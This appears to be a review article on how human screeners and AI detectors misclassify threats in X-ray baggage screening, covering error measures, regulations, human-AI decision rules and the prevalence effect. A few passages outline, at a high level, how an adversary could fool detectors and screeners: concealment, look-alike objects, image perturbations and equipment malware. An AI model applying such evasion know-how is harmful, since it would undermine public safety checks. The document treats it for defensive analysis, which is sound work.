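# Human and machine misclassification of threats in image-based security screening, in routine and adversarial conditions

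## How image-based screening works and how its errors are counted

Image-based security screening uses X-ray and similar images to look for threats without opening every bag or searching every person by hand. A threat here is any prohibited item, such as a weapon, an explosive or a banned battery. Airports, metro systems, courts, prisons and cargo ports all use this kind of screening. A screener is a person trained to inspect the images and decide whether a bag or passenger may pass. Increasingly, screeners have help from a detector, which is image-recognition software that marks or classifies possible threats.

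Both screeners and detectors can clear a threat or stop a harmless bag, either in routine use or because someone deliberately caused the error. The value of combining them depends largely on whether they make mistakes on the same bags. A detector's advice can correct a screener's mistakes on images the detector classifies correctly, but when both misclassify the same images, the advice mostly adds unwarranted confidence.

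Small error rates matter because checkpoints screen so many bags. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American checkpoints, screened 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to what Sununu (2026) told a committee of the US Congress on behalf of the airlines in *TSA Modernization*. At that volume, each percentage point of false alarms means about 21 million bags to search a year.

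### From bag to image

A cabin bag rides a conveyor belt into a scanner, where an X-ray beam passes through it to sensors on the other side. Whatever lies in the way weakens the beam. For a single material the relation is

I = I₀ e^(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity going in, I the intensity coming out, x the thickness of the material and μ its attenuation coefficient, a measure of how strongly each centimetre absorbs. Dense materials have a high μ and let little through.

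One reading can't separate thickness from material, because it gives only the product μx. Modern machines therefore measure at two X-ray energies. Absorption changes with energy at a different rate in different elements, so comparing the two readings gives an estimate of the material's effective atomic number (roughly, how heavy its atoms are on average). The machine then uses a look-up table to turn intensity and atomic number into a colour (Akcay and Breckon, 2020, *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*). These colours are unrelated to the object's visible colours. On the scanner used in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019), organic materials appear orange, metals blue, and materials in between green.

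Now put several objects in the beam's path. The exponents add up:

I = I₀ e^(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …))

The sensor records only the total along each line of sight, not which object lay on top or where one stopped and the next began. A book, a charger and a shoe in the same line of sight therefore merge into one patch of the flat X-ray image, whereas in a photograph the nearer object would hide the farther ones. A second view from another angle helps, and the scanner in the study by Liang and colleagues takes two views at right angles, but sometimes neither is informative.

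Computed tomography (CT) is designed to separate objects that overlap in a single X-ray image. At the checkpoint, an X-ray camera spins around the conveyor belt and takes hundreds of images of each bag (TSA, 2020). Each image measures the total absorption along straight lines through the bag. With enough lines in enough directions, a computer can calculate the absorption in each small cell of the volume and build a three-dimensional model. The officer can rotate this model on three axes (TSA, 2018) but still has to recognise what it shows.

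### Where the software comes in

Two sorts of detector work on these images, and they differ in what they look for.

The older sort finds explosives by their material. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), an explosives detection system must work regardless of the material's shape, position or orientation. It must raise an alarm when it detects explosive material, when it detects an item that prevents such detection, and when the contents are too dense to analyse. (A 2023 amendment added chemicals to the first two conditions.) An alarm can therefore mean either that the machine found something or that it could not rule something out.

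Newer software recognises objects such as guns and knives, largely by how they look in the image. European regulators call it automated prohibited items detection software.

The response to an alarm depends on whether the explosives system or the prohibited-items software raised it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) sets out the procedure for cabin bags. An alarm from the explosives system sends the bag to another screening method, such as a hand search or a test for explosive traces. This is an automated decision, in which the detector's alarm leads to further search whatever the screener thinks. However, if the explosives system was installed before July 2023 and runs without the newer software, the screener may resolve the alarm unless the identity of an article is unclear. An alarm from the prohibited-items software goes to the screener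 to be resolved "to the satisfaction of the screener". This makes it AI advice, meaning a detector's output shown to a person who keeps the decision.

The same regulation also covers bags that cause no alarm. A screener must view every image from plain X-ray equipment, but with an explosives detection system, the prohibited-items software can analyse the image instead. An airport can therefore run its lanes so that screeners see only the images on which the software has alarmed. Screeners make the final decision on those bags, but every other bag is cleared without a screener viewing its image, so they cannot catch threats the software misses.

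Automatic explosives detection is well established. In *Oversight Hearing*, McNeill (2025), then head of the TSA, counted 968 CT machines, 43% of the planned total, at 255 of 432 US commercial airports in April 2025. That matches the programme size of 2,263 systems given by Passenger Terminal Today. Older X-ray machines still handle much of the remaining screening. *Hearing Report*, the American Association of Airport Executives' account of a January 2026 congressional hearing, gives 2042 as the completion date for the CT rollout. Sununu's testimony four months later gives 2049 for CT and 2042 for identity-document readers, but these dates are probably swapped, since McNeill and the airport executives both give 2049 for the identity technology.

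Weapon detection is at a much earlier stage. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, tests screening equipment and publishes lists of what passes. The July 2026 list of prohibited-items software from ECAC (2026) is two pages long, while the list of explosives detection systems for cabin bags from ECAC (2026) is 32. The software list names two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, whose products ECAC first notified in January and April of that year. Both products meet Standard 1, one of three standards in EU law. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reported that the Smiths approval covers alarm-only screening, in which people look only at the images that trigger an alarm. In the United States, the TSA is still exploring such uses of AI, according to a 2026 working paper at ICAO, the United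 Nations' civil aviation agency.

An entry on the ECAC list means that a product passed a test. It doesn't show how many screening lanes use the product, and the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) gives no count of installations. The official record therefore supports little more than the claim that weapon detection has been approved in Europe and is beginning to be used.

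### How a detector learns

A weapon detector is a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. It starts with no rules about what a gun looks like, and people train it on images in which they have already marked any weapons.

The TSA-funded prototype by Liang and colleagues shows what that takes. The team packed various bags with clothes, electronics and other ordinary things, added one of 182 threat items, and scanned each bag in various positions. They collected about 3,400 to 3,500 images for each threat category. Human labellers then drew the tightest possible box around the threat in every view and recorded its category (firearm, sharp, blunt weapon, or liquid). Packing, scanning and labelling took over 400 hours of work.

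In training, the network receives an image and predicts where the threats are. The training program measures how far the prediction is from the human label and slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the error. It then repeats this step with another image, and the networks in this study went through about 200,000 such steps. They had already learned to find everyday objects in ordinary photographs, which reduces the number of X-ray images they need.

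For each new scan, the trained network outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, width, height, category and confidence score. The more accurate of the two designs the team tried produces this list in two stages. It first lays a grid of candidate boxes over the whole image and scores each for how likely it is to contain any object. It then classifies the best candidates and adjusts their edges. The scanner shows the operator only the boxes whose confidence score exceeds a threshold that people choose. Training raises this score for boxes that resemble the labelled threats, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of a real threat.

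### Testing screeners with stored threats

It is hard to measure a screener's performance at work because real threats hardly ever appear, and when a screener misses one, usually nobody finds out. The standard solution is threat image projection. The system merges a stored X-ray image of a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag, or shows a stored image of a whole bag with a threat inside. The screener gets no warning and either responds or doesn't, and then a message reveals the projected threat.

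According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use threat image projection to show screeners threats more often than they would otherwise see them, to give them feedback, and to score each screener. At many airports, a screener who falls below a minimum score has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work. At the European airport in this study, screeners caught 88% of projected threats; earlier studies found rates between about 80% and 90%.

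How far the 88% can be trusted depends on how realistic the images look. The same researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from the airport's own machines. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, and that 26% showed an implausible scene; 34% had at least one of the two problems. A screener who has learned to spot the visible flaws will score well without having recognised a weapon, so the 88% may overstate how well screeners detect real ones. The researchers still think the method serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images passed as realistic.

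A second limitation, which gets less attention, is that projection gives a clean count of threats caught and missed but not of false alarms. When a screener flags an image with nothing projected into it, that may be a mistake or a sound suspicion about the bag's real contents. If the score counts only threats caught, a screener who stopped every bag would get 100%.

Screeners in alarm-only lanes see only the images that trigger an alarm, so they can't be tested on the others. In February 2026, ECAC was preparing a concept paper on threat image projection for prohibited-items software and for alarm-only procedures (ECAC, 2026).

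### Counting errors

A screener, human or machine, either stops a bag or clears it. Stopping a bag that contains a threat is a hit, clearing such a bag is a miss, and stopping a harmless bag is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of threats stopped, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false alarm rate F is the share of harmless bags stopped.

Neither H nor F is much use alone, as the example of the screener who stops everything shows. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology that developed from work on radar operators, combines them into two other quantities, sensitivity and criterion. The theory assumes that every bag gives the judge some amount of evidence for a threat. Threats usually give more evidence than harmless bags, but the amounts for each follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The judge picks a cut-off and says "threat" to everything above it.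 Sensitivity is the distance between the curves, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off, which determines how readily the judge says "threat".

To get from rates to distances, the function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, higher proportions give positive numbers, and lower ones give negative numbers. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

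A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell threats from harmless bags. When c is 0, the cut-off is halfway between the curves. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "threat", and a negative c means the judge is quick to say it.

A hypothetical screener who stops 90 of 100 test threats and 50 of 1,000 harmless bags has a hit rate H of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.05. Since z(0.90) is about 1.282 and z(0.05) is about −1.645, d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. The criterion is −(1.282 − 1.645)/2, or about 0.18, which means the screener is slightly reluctant to stop bags.

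Suppose the airport now tells this screener to be more careful, or an engineer lowers the confidence threshold on a detector with the same rates. The curves stay where they are and only the cut-off moves:

| Cut-off | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.726 | 0.01 | 2.93 | 0.86 |
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Lower | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.93 | −0.18 |

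Lowering the cut-off halves the misses, from 10 in 100 to 5, but doubles the false alarms. The judge is no better than before at telling a threat from a harmless bag. On 2.1 billion bags, the extra false alarms would come to about 105 million more searches a year. Catching more threats may justify those searches, but reporting only the hit rate would hide the trade-off and make the change look like an improvement. A real improvement would be, for example, H = 0.95 with F still at 0.05, which gives a d′ of about 3.29.

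These formulas assume that both bell curves have the same spread. If they don't, d′ changes with the cut-off, so comparisons between a cautious judge and a lenient one become less reliable. The formulas also fail at perfect scores, because z(1) is infinite. To avoid the first problem, researchers can plot hit rate against false alarm rate at every cut-off and measure the area under the curve. Akcay and Breckon list this area among the field's standard measures. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance, and would be about 0.98 for the invented screener, assuming equal spreads.

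Studies of detectors often report mean average precision, which scores individual boxes, whereas d′ scores whole bags. A box counts as correct if it has the right category and overlaps the human-drawn box enough, commonly when the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, recall is the share of real threats that it boxes correctly, and average precision summarises the two over all thresholds. The best network in the study by Liang and colleagues scored 0.941, which is not a hit rate and doesn't mean that the network caught 94% of threats. Precision also depends on how common threats are in the test images, and most of the bags in that study contained one, whereas few bags at a checkpoint do.

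### Routine traffic and deliberate interference

All of these rates are averages over some collection of bags, so they depend on who packed the bags. In the business-as-usual condition, nobody has arranged the contents to defeat screening, but some bags still contain real threats. Liang and colleagues cite 4,239 firearms found in carry-on bags in the United States in 2018, and a gun that its owner forgot about counts as routine traffic. In the adversarial condition, someone has deliberately changed the objects, their surroundings or the image to cause a wrong decision.

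One reason to keep the two apart is statistical. Two judges could both have a hit rate of 0.90, even though one has a one-in-ten chance of missing any threat and the other always catches nine kinds of threat and always misses a tenth. If all ten kinds turn up equally often, as they might in routine traffic, both judges miss the same share of threats on average, so their hit rates don't distinguish them. Against an attacker who knows which kind the second judge misses, the first still catches 90% and the second catches nothing.

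Test collections often mix routine and adversarial conditions. Liang and colleagues had their bag packers hide threats inventively among ordinary belongings to imitate malicious passengers. Akcay and Breckon describe a British government collection that pairs 4,680 images of expertly concealed firearms with 67,672 harmless images from commercial screening operations. A hit rate from that collection reflects a simulated adversarial condition and a false alarm rate reflects routine traffic, so a d′ computed from the two would not cleanly describe either condition.

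Two of the three broad kinds of deliberate interference change the image that the screener and the detector share, so either could in principle mislead both at once. The first uses harmless objects that resemble a threat in the image, which increases false alarms. Many such objects also appear by accident in routine traffic. The second makes a real threat hard to recognise, which increases misses.

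The third kind of attack targets the software. It includes changes to an image that a person would hardly notice but that alter a detector's output, as well as tampering with the equipment itself. In a risk assessment of detection equipment at airports, ports and borders, the European Commission and national authorities ranked malware that compromises equipment and data integrity among the top risks. An attack on the software can leave the screener's picture looking normal. A person who examines the image might then still catch what the detector missed, but on an alarm-only lane that person would never see it.

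## Three views on what AI advice should do

A lane with both a screener and a detector needs rules for whether the screener can cancel an alarm when the two disagree, and whether the screener should see the alarm before looking at the bag. There are roughly three views. Some people would combine the two judgements, because people and software make different mistakes. Others would let the alarm stand, because screeners cancel too many correct alarms. A third group would protect the screener's independent judgement, because an attacker may fool both the screener and the detector with one bag, and advice makes their mistakes more alike.

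### Combine the two judgements

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, make the most direct case for combining human and machine judgment. They work for a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and a Beijing technology company. They argue that people are better at learning and reasoning, while software is fast and consistent and doesn't tire during a shift. The two, they write, "each have advantages and are highly complementary".

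If that is right, the mistakes should differ too. A tired screener may overlook a common item that the software recognises, and the software may fail on an unusual one that an experienced screener can work out. A procedure is then needed that lets each compensate for the other's mistakes, and Huang and colleagues offer two. Under "Reject-priority", the software's alarms are final and a screener checks every bag it cleared, so either can stop a bag. Under "Clear-priority", the software's clearances are final and a screener checks only its alarms, so a bag is stopped only when both flag it.

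Some arithmetic shows why this is attractive. Suppose each judge has the rates of the hypothetical screener in the previous section, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 |
| Either judge can stop a bag | 0.99 | 0.0975 | 3.62 |
| Both judges must object | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 3.68 |

Both rules separate threats from harmless bags better than one judge can. If a single judge lowered the cut-off until the false alarm rate reached 0.0975, the hit rate would rise only to about 0.95, compared with 0.99 under the either-judge rule. This advantage of the pair over either member is called complementarity. It depends heavily on the two judges making errors independently. If they missed exactly the same threats, the either-judge rule would still miss 10% of all threats.

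Huang and colleagues recommend Reject-priority for airports and borders, and Clear-priority for parcels and rush-hour metro lines. They warn that Clear-priority may make screeners less vigilant and too dependent on the machine. They could not observe this effect because they calculated the combined decisions from inspectors' recorded choices and the software's output on the same images.

That leaves open whether a person can do the combining by looking at the advice and weighing it. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, concedes that human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, and gives baggage screening as one example. It still rejects removing the human, since that would hold performance at the AI's level and give up any chance of exceeding it. Its remedy is better advice. A detector could show low, medium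 or high confidence, or tell the screener which kinds of object it handles badly. It could also refer a case to the screener when it is unsure or when the screener is known to be good at that kind of case. (A list of the detector's weak spots would also interest an attacker, a problem that doesn't arise in most of the article's other examples.)

### Let the alarm stand

The main advocates of this view belong to one Swiss research group. Adrian Schwaninger co-wrote the three papers that argue for it and chairs CASRA, a Zurich centre for security research that makes the same case in its newsletter. They argue against on-screen alarm resolution, in which a screener looks at the area the explosives detector has marked and decides whether the alarm is right. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) proposed considering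 an automated decision instead, even though it would cause slightly more false alarms.

The argument starts from how rare threats are. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), only one or two in a hundred checkpoint images contain an explosive, and those explosives are simulated ones that airports and authorities add as tests. According to CASRA, the explosives detectors then common on multi-view X-ray machines detected about 86% of explosives and gave false alarms on about 20% of images without one. Out of 10,000 images with 100 simulated explosives, such a detector would alarm correctly on 86 and falsely on 1,980, so only about one alarm in 24 would be correct.

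A screener who sees this every day learns that alarms are usually wrong and starts to dismiss them, including some of the correct ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It is a failure of compliance, the degree to which people act on alarms. It can happen without laziness or hostility to machines, because a screener who dismissed every alarm in this example would be right 23 times out of 24.

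What does the power to cancel do to the hit rate? Let H be the detector's hit rate, k the share of its correct alarms that the screener upholds, and u the share of the threats it misses that the screener finds anyway. Then

hit rate with AI advice = kH + u(1 − H)

hit rate with an automated decision = H + u(1 − H)

The difference is (1 − k)H, which can't be negative. With H at 0.80 and k at 0.75, 20 more threats in every 100 are missed when screeners can cancel alarms. Cancelling an alarm can spare a passenger a needless search, but it can't catch a threat. The comparison assumes that u is the same in both cases, so that screeners search just as carefully when they can't overrule the machine.

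Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, therefore recommend always sending an alarmed bag to further search. They still want screeners to inspect every image for bombs as well as guns and knives, because detectors miss some bombs that a person can see. In the equations, this inspection keeps u above zero.

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason unrelated to crying wolf. An alarm may be a miscue, which marks a harmless area while the real threat lies elsewhere in the same image. A screener who correctly judges the marked area harmless may then clear the bag, whereas a search of the whole bag could still find the threat.

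Some countries have kept on-screen resolution because of the cost of sending every alarmed bag to a second search. CASRA calls it impractical to send 20% of bags but thinks 5% is feasible without more staff, and it expects CT machines to bring false alarms down to about that level. Its rule of thumb is that screeners should be told to send on every alarmed bag if fewer than half of the alarms are correct, which is almost always the case in practice. In the example above, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% before half the alarms were correct, and real explosives are far rarer than simulated ones.

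This view is close to existing practice for explosives. CASRA reported in 2021 that airports in most countries with explosives detectors already used automated decisions, as European law now requires for newer systems. The view would change weapon detection more, because screeners still resolve those alarms. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a second search could resolve them too if the software is accurate enough. In 2022, CASRA's *News & Newsletter* went further and raised the possibility of screening a share of cabin bags with no human inspection. That would set u to zero for those bags, and it is hard to reconcile with the group's advice that screeners inspect every image.

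### Protect independent judgement

Nobody seems to have argued for this view as a whole in baggage screening. It follows from premises that people have defended separately, mostly in other fields.

One premise is that some people will deliberately try to defeat security systems. A commentary from AFCEA, an American association for military communications, says that deliberate attacks on image classifiers might be rare in everyday life but not in defence or security, where opponents have "the time, energy and ability" to construct them. In baggage research, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) built an adversarial set of images to test firearm detectors, described in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

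The next premise is that two judges can fail together even if neither knows what the other decided. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for breast X-rays, where software marks possible tumours for a human reader. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

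The covariance is positive when images that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that in routine traffic 90% of threats are easy, and each judge misses 5% of those, while 10% are hard, and each judge misses 55% of those. Each judge then misses 10% of threats overall. If their errors were independent across all threats, both would miss 1% of them, but if their errors are independent only within each group, both miss 3.25%. An attacker who sends only hard threats gets past both judges 30% of the time.

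When the screener in this example misses a routine threat, the chance that the detector also misses it is 32.5%, rather than its overall miss rate of 10%. For the attacker's bags, the chance is 55%. A supervisor who relies on the routine miss rates will therefore treat the second "clear" as much stronger evidence than it is.

So far the judges have worked separately. Advice can tie them together, and Strigini and colleagues have a measure for how closely. Let t be the human's miss rate when the software misses a threat, minus the human's miss rate when the software marks it. Then, for images of similar difficulty,

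human's miss rate = miss rate when the software is right + t × software's miss rate

At t = 0, the human misses just as many threats whether the software is right or wrong. At t = 1, the human's decision is right exactly when the software's is, so anyone who gets a threat past the software also gets it past the checkpoint.

Take two screeners who each work with a detector that misses 10% of threats. One misses 8% of the threats that the detector marks and 28% of those it doesn't, so t is 0.2. The other misses 4% and 64%, so t is 0.6. Both miss 10% overall, and no routine statistic of hits and misses for the whole lane would distinguish them. Now suppose an attacker silences the detector without changing what the screener sees. If the screeners react as before, the first misses 28% of threats and the second 64%. (A high t isn't proof that the advice caused the misses, since both judges may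 simply be struggling with the same images. Strigini and colleagues make this point themselves.)

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways a silent detector can make a trained person miss something. Some readers search less of the image, sometimes because false prompts have used up their time. Others demand stronger evidence before acting on something the software hasn't marked, which in signal detection terms means their criterion has moved for the unmarked parts of the image. Alberdi and colleagues therefore think the usual explanation, complacency, is too simple. Reliance here means taking no action because there is no alarm. People can rely on software they openly distrust, so telling screeners to trust it less may not help.

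Strigini and colleagues thought that readers are better protected from the machine's bias if they judge the X-ray alone before looking at the software's marks. They doubted that readers would always follow this order, because looking at everything together is faster.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a decision rule. A human and an AI decide independently. If they agree, the decision is final, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. With the rates used earlier and fully independent errors, this rule would miss 2.8% of threats and stop about 0.7% of harmless bags, and the second human would have to check only 9.5% of harmless bags. Berger and colleagues tested it on tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, but not on baggage or against an adversary. An adversary is a serious problem for the rule, because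 a bag that fools both the first human and the AI never reaches the second human.

### The four questions that divide them

These views overlap. Reject-priority already lets the alarm stand. A checkpoint could also have screeners record their own verdict before seeing any advice and still search every alarmed bag. The choice among the views depends on four empirical questions: how well each judge performs on routine traffic, how well each performs against an adversary, whether their errors fall on the same images, and whether screeners use advice well.

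| Question | Combine the judgements | Let the alarm stand | Protect independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine traffic | Both are good, and about equally so | The detector beats screeners on the threats it is built to find and has few false alarms | Screeners are good without advice |
| Adversary | What fools one judge usually fails on the other | The detector still alarms, or screeners catch what it misses | Some attacks fool both judges, but screeners still catch others that fool the detector |
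| Same errors | Rarely | Matters only for threats without an alarm | Often enough to make agreement weak evidence |
| Use of advice | Screeners accept correct advice and reject wrong advice | Screeners cancel too many correct alarms | Wrong or missing alarms lead screeners into the detector's errors |

Combining human and machine decisions helps only when the two judges are of similar quality, because a much weaker one adds little. Berger and colleagues find that their rule is most likely to beat both the machine and a human majority when the two accuracies are close and the decisions are not too correlated. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) uses a small simulation of metro screening and finds that the human adds less as the detector improves. Even where combining works better today, automated decisions could therefore work better after the next software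 update.

The second and third questions also raise a difficulty for the case for independence. The more often an adversary can fool the screener and the software at once, the less their agreement shows that a bag is safe, but the less an independent screener can do about it. If every attack that fooled the software also fooled the screener, protecting the screener's judgement would achieve nothing, and the checkpoint would need evidence from outside the image, such as a hand search of some bags that both had cleared. Independent judgement helps most against attacks on the software alone, because the screener still sees a normal image.

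A fixed rule such as Reject-priority is easier for screeners to use than AI advice, because they never have to decide when to trust the machine. The same screener could also combine low compliance with high reliance, dismissing correct alarms but searching less carefully when there is no alarm. The advocates of automated decisions and of independent judgement would then both be right about how people use advice.

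## How screeners and detectors perform on routine traffic

The most direct comparison of people and software on routine traffic comes from Huang and colleagues, the Chinese team behind the Reject-priority and Clear-priority rules. They collected 33,819 X-ray images from checkpoints at a hub airport, along with the decisions that more than 100 screeners had made about those bags during normal work. They then ran a neural network detector, which their group had developed earlier, on the same images. A security expert later reviewed the images and judged which decisions were right.

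The expert found a prohibited item in 8,627 bags and none in the other 25,192. Screeners stopped 7,787 of the bags with a prohibited item and 1,224 of those without one. The detector stopped 8,288 of the bags with a prohibited item and 4,952 of those without one.

| | Screeners | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90.3% | 96.1% |
| False alarm rate | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| d′ | 2.96 | 2.61 |
| c | 0.18 | −0.45 |

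Huang and colleagues published the counts and the hit rates (which they call recall); the other three rows are calculated from their counts. The "false alarm rate" they report, 13.6% for people and 37.4% for the machine, is the share of stopped bags that were harmless, rather than the share of harmless bags that were stopped.

The detector catches more threats than the screeners, but its sensitivity (d′) is lower. Its hit rate is higher because it flags bags on weaker evidence, which also produces four times as many false alarms. The detector processed the whole set in 56 minutes, while the screeners took 11,928 minutes, or about 21 seconds a bag.

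The screeners' lead in d′ is less solid than it looks, because d′ assumes that harmless bags and threats have equally wide bell curves. For baggage images that assumption seems to be wrong. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Basel, recommends a relative of d′ that drops it:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

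Here s is the spread of the curve for harmless bags divided by the spread of the curve for threats. When s = 1, the formula reduces to d′. In earlier research on baggage images, s was about 0.6, and Buser estimated it at 0.65. With s at 0.6, Huang and colleagues' counts give nearly equal d_a values of 2.78 for the screeners and 2.75 for the detector.

The difference between the two measures matters in practice. If an engineer raised the detector's threshold until it stopped only 4.9% of harmless bags, as the screeners did, it would catch about 83% of threats with equal spreads, clearly fewer than the screeners' 90%. With s at 0.6, it would also catch about 90%. The 0.6 figure comes from studies of people, though, and the published counts give only one point on the detector's curve, so they can't show which value of s suits the software. The fairest reading is probably that the screeners and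 the detector are about equally good but use very different cut-offs, which is roughly what the argument for combining their judgements requires.

Both hit rates are upper limits. The published table has no row for threats that the screener and the detector both cleared, so the 8,627 threats include only those that at least one of them stopped. If both had cleared another 200, the hit rates would be 88.2% and 93.9%. The expert also worked from X-ray images and could have overlooked threats.

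A bigger limitation is that few of the rejected images showed weapons. Of the 9,011 images that screeners rejected, 82% showed power banks and another 16% showed cosmetics, liquids, lighters or lithium batteries. Only 144 images, or 1.6%, fell into a rare group that included knives, tools, alcohol and mercury. The detector's 13,240 rejections all belonged to the five common groups. Missing all 144 rare items would lower a detector's score by less than two percentage points, so it could score 96% without ever recognising a knife. The study is good evidence of how people and software handle everyday contraband, but it provides almost none about weapons.

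### Rare threats

Screeners probably do worse on the rare items than on the power banks, because people more often miss things that seldom appear. About a quarter of the bags in this collection contained something prohibited, but only about one image in 235 contained an item from the rare group.

People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence, the share of images containing a target, is low. This is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, psychologists who study visual search, cut prevalence from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage task, and the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments with other images found similar increases, from 10% to 30% or 40%, when only prevalence changed.

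An obvious objection is that the volunteers in such experiments are mostly not trained screeners. Buser and her co-workers therefore tested 71 professionals, who each inspected baggage images for an hour on two occasions some weeks apart. On one occasion half of the images contained a gun, knife or bomb, and on the other one in eight did. The professionals caught fewer threats when threats were rarer. They also stopped fewer harmless bags and decided faster. (One in eight is still far more than a checkpoint sees, so the test probably shows only part of the effect.)

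The drop in both hits and false alarms suggests that the screeners' criterion moved while their ability stayed the same. The best evidence on this point is a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a condition with 1–30% prevalence against one with 40–60%. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and the criterion differed by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The criterion shift did not differ detectably between novices and professionals, a group that included both radiologists and airport security officers.

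Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished and that the true average is below 1.8. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the rest lacked the necessary data. But it would take a lot of missing evidence to make the effect disappear, and the range in which they expect future results to fall doesn't include zero.

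The choice between d′ and d_a matters here too, because d′ can rise when a screener only becomes more reluctant to report threats. Suppose the hypothetical screener with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 becomes more reluctant, until the hit rate is 0.70. If s is 0.6, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.2%. Misses have tripled and the screener's ability hasn't changed, but d′ has risen from 2.93 to 3.43, while d_a stays at 2.75. Buser's professionals showed this pattern, with a higher d′ when threats were rarer. She finds it implausible that people get both better and faster at finding threats by meeting fewer of them, and concludes that the measure is at fault.

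A single criterion may not fully explain these decisions, however. According to a leading account that Caruso and colleagues describe, searchers have one threshold for how much evidence they need to call an object a target and another for how long they look before giving up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, which supports the idea that they give up sooner. So some of the extra misses are probably objects that the searcher saw and dismissed, and others are objects that the searcher never looked at. Urging screeners to be more suspicious might help with the dismissed objects but wouldn't do much for the unseen ones.

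In the pooled studies, the prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms a correct "nothing there", which teaches people to expect nothing. Checkpoint screeners rarely get such feedback, so, as Caruso and colleagues point out, laboratory studies that give it constantly may exaggerate the problem at airports.

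Threat image projection counters the effect by making threats more common, but only modestly. Buser puts the usual rate at 1–4% of images, and most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%. Even with projection, then, screeners see threats at rates where experiments find a strong effect. Wolfe and colleagues got a more promising result by inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare ones. People became more willing to report a target and stayed that way when targets became rare again.

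A detector with a fixed threshold does not have this problem, because its cut-off stays the same even after a thousand harmless bags in a row.

### Time on task

European law lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. Then they must take a 10-minute break or move to another job, such as searching bags by hand. Buser tentatively traces the rule to classic laboratory research on vigilance, in which people watch a display for simple, rare signals. After 15 to 20 minutes, they often lose sensitivity, missing more signals and raising more false alarms, and they react more slowly.

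Baggage screening seems to tire people differently, if at all. In Buser's hour-long test, one group took a break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Neither group's sensitivity fell, and it rose a little after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people were warming up. The breaks made no difference to performance, but the group without them reported more distress.

Screeners' criterion for stopping a bag shifted between the first and second 20 minutes, then held steady. They became more willing to stop bags when half of the images contained threats and less willing when one in eight did. They had been told these proportions beforehand, but apparently had to experience them before they adjusted. Part of the apparent effect of time may therefore be the onset of the prevalence effect.

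Because a laboratory test has no passengers or real consequences, the researchers followed it with four months of normal work at an international airport. Screeners in a room away from the checkpoint could inspect images for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. The analysis covered 1,170 sessions with about 250,000 images, more than 6,000 of them with projected threats. The hit rate fell over time only in sessions where screeners had to inspect many images per minute. Regardless of workload, screeners rejected slightly fewer bags and decided slightly faster as a session went on. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, with sessions of up to half an hour, also found a decline only under high workload, of just two percentage points.

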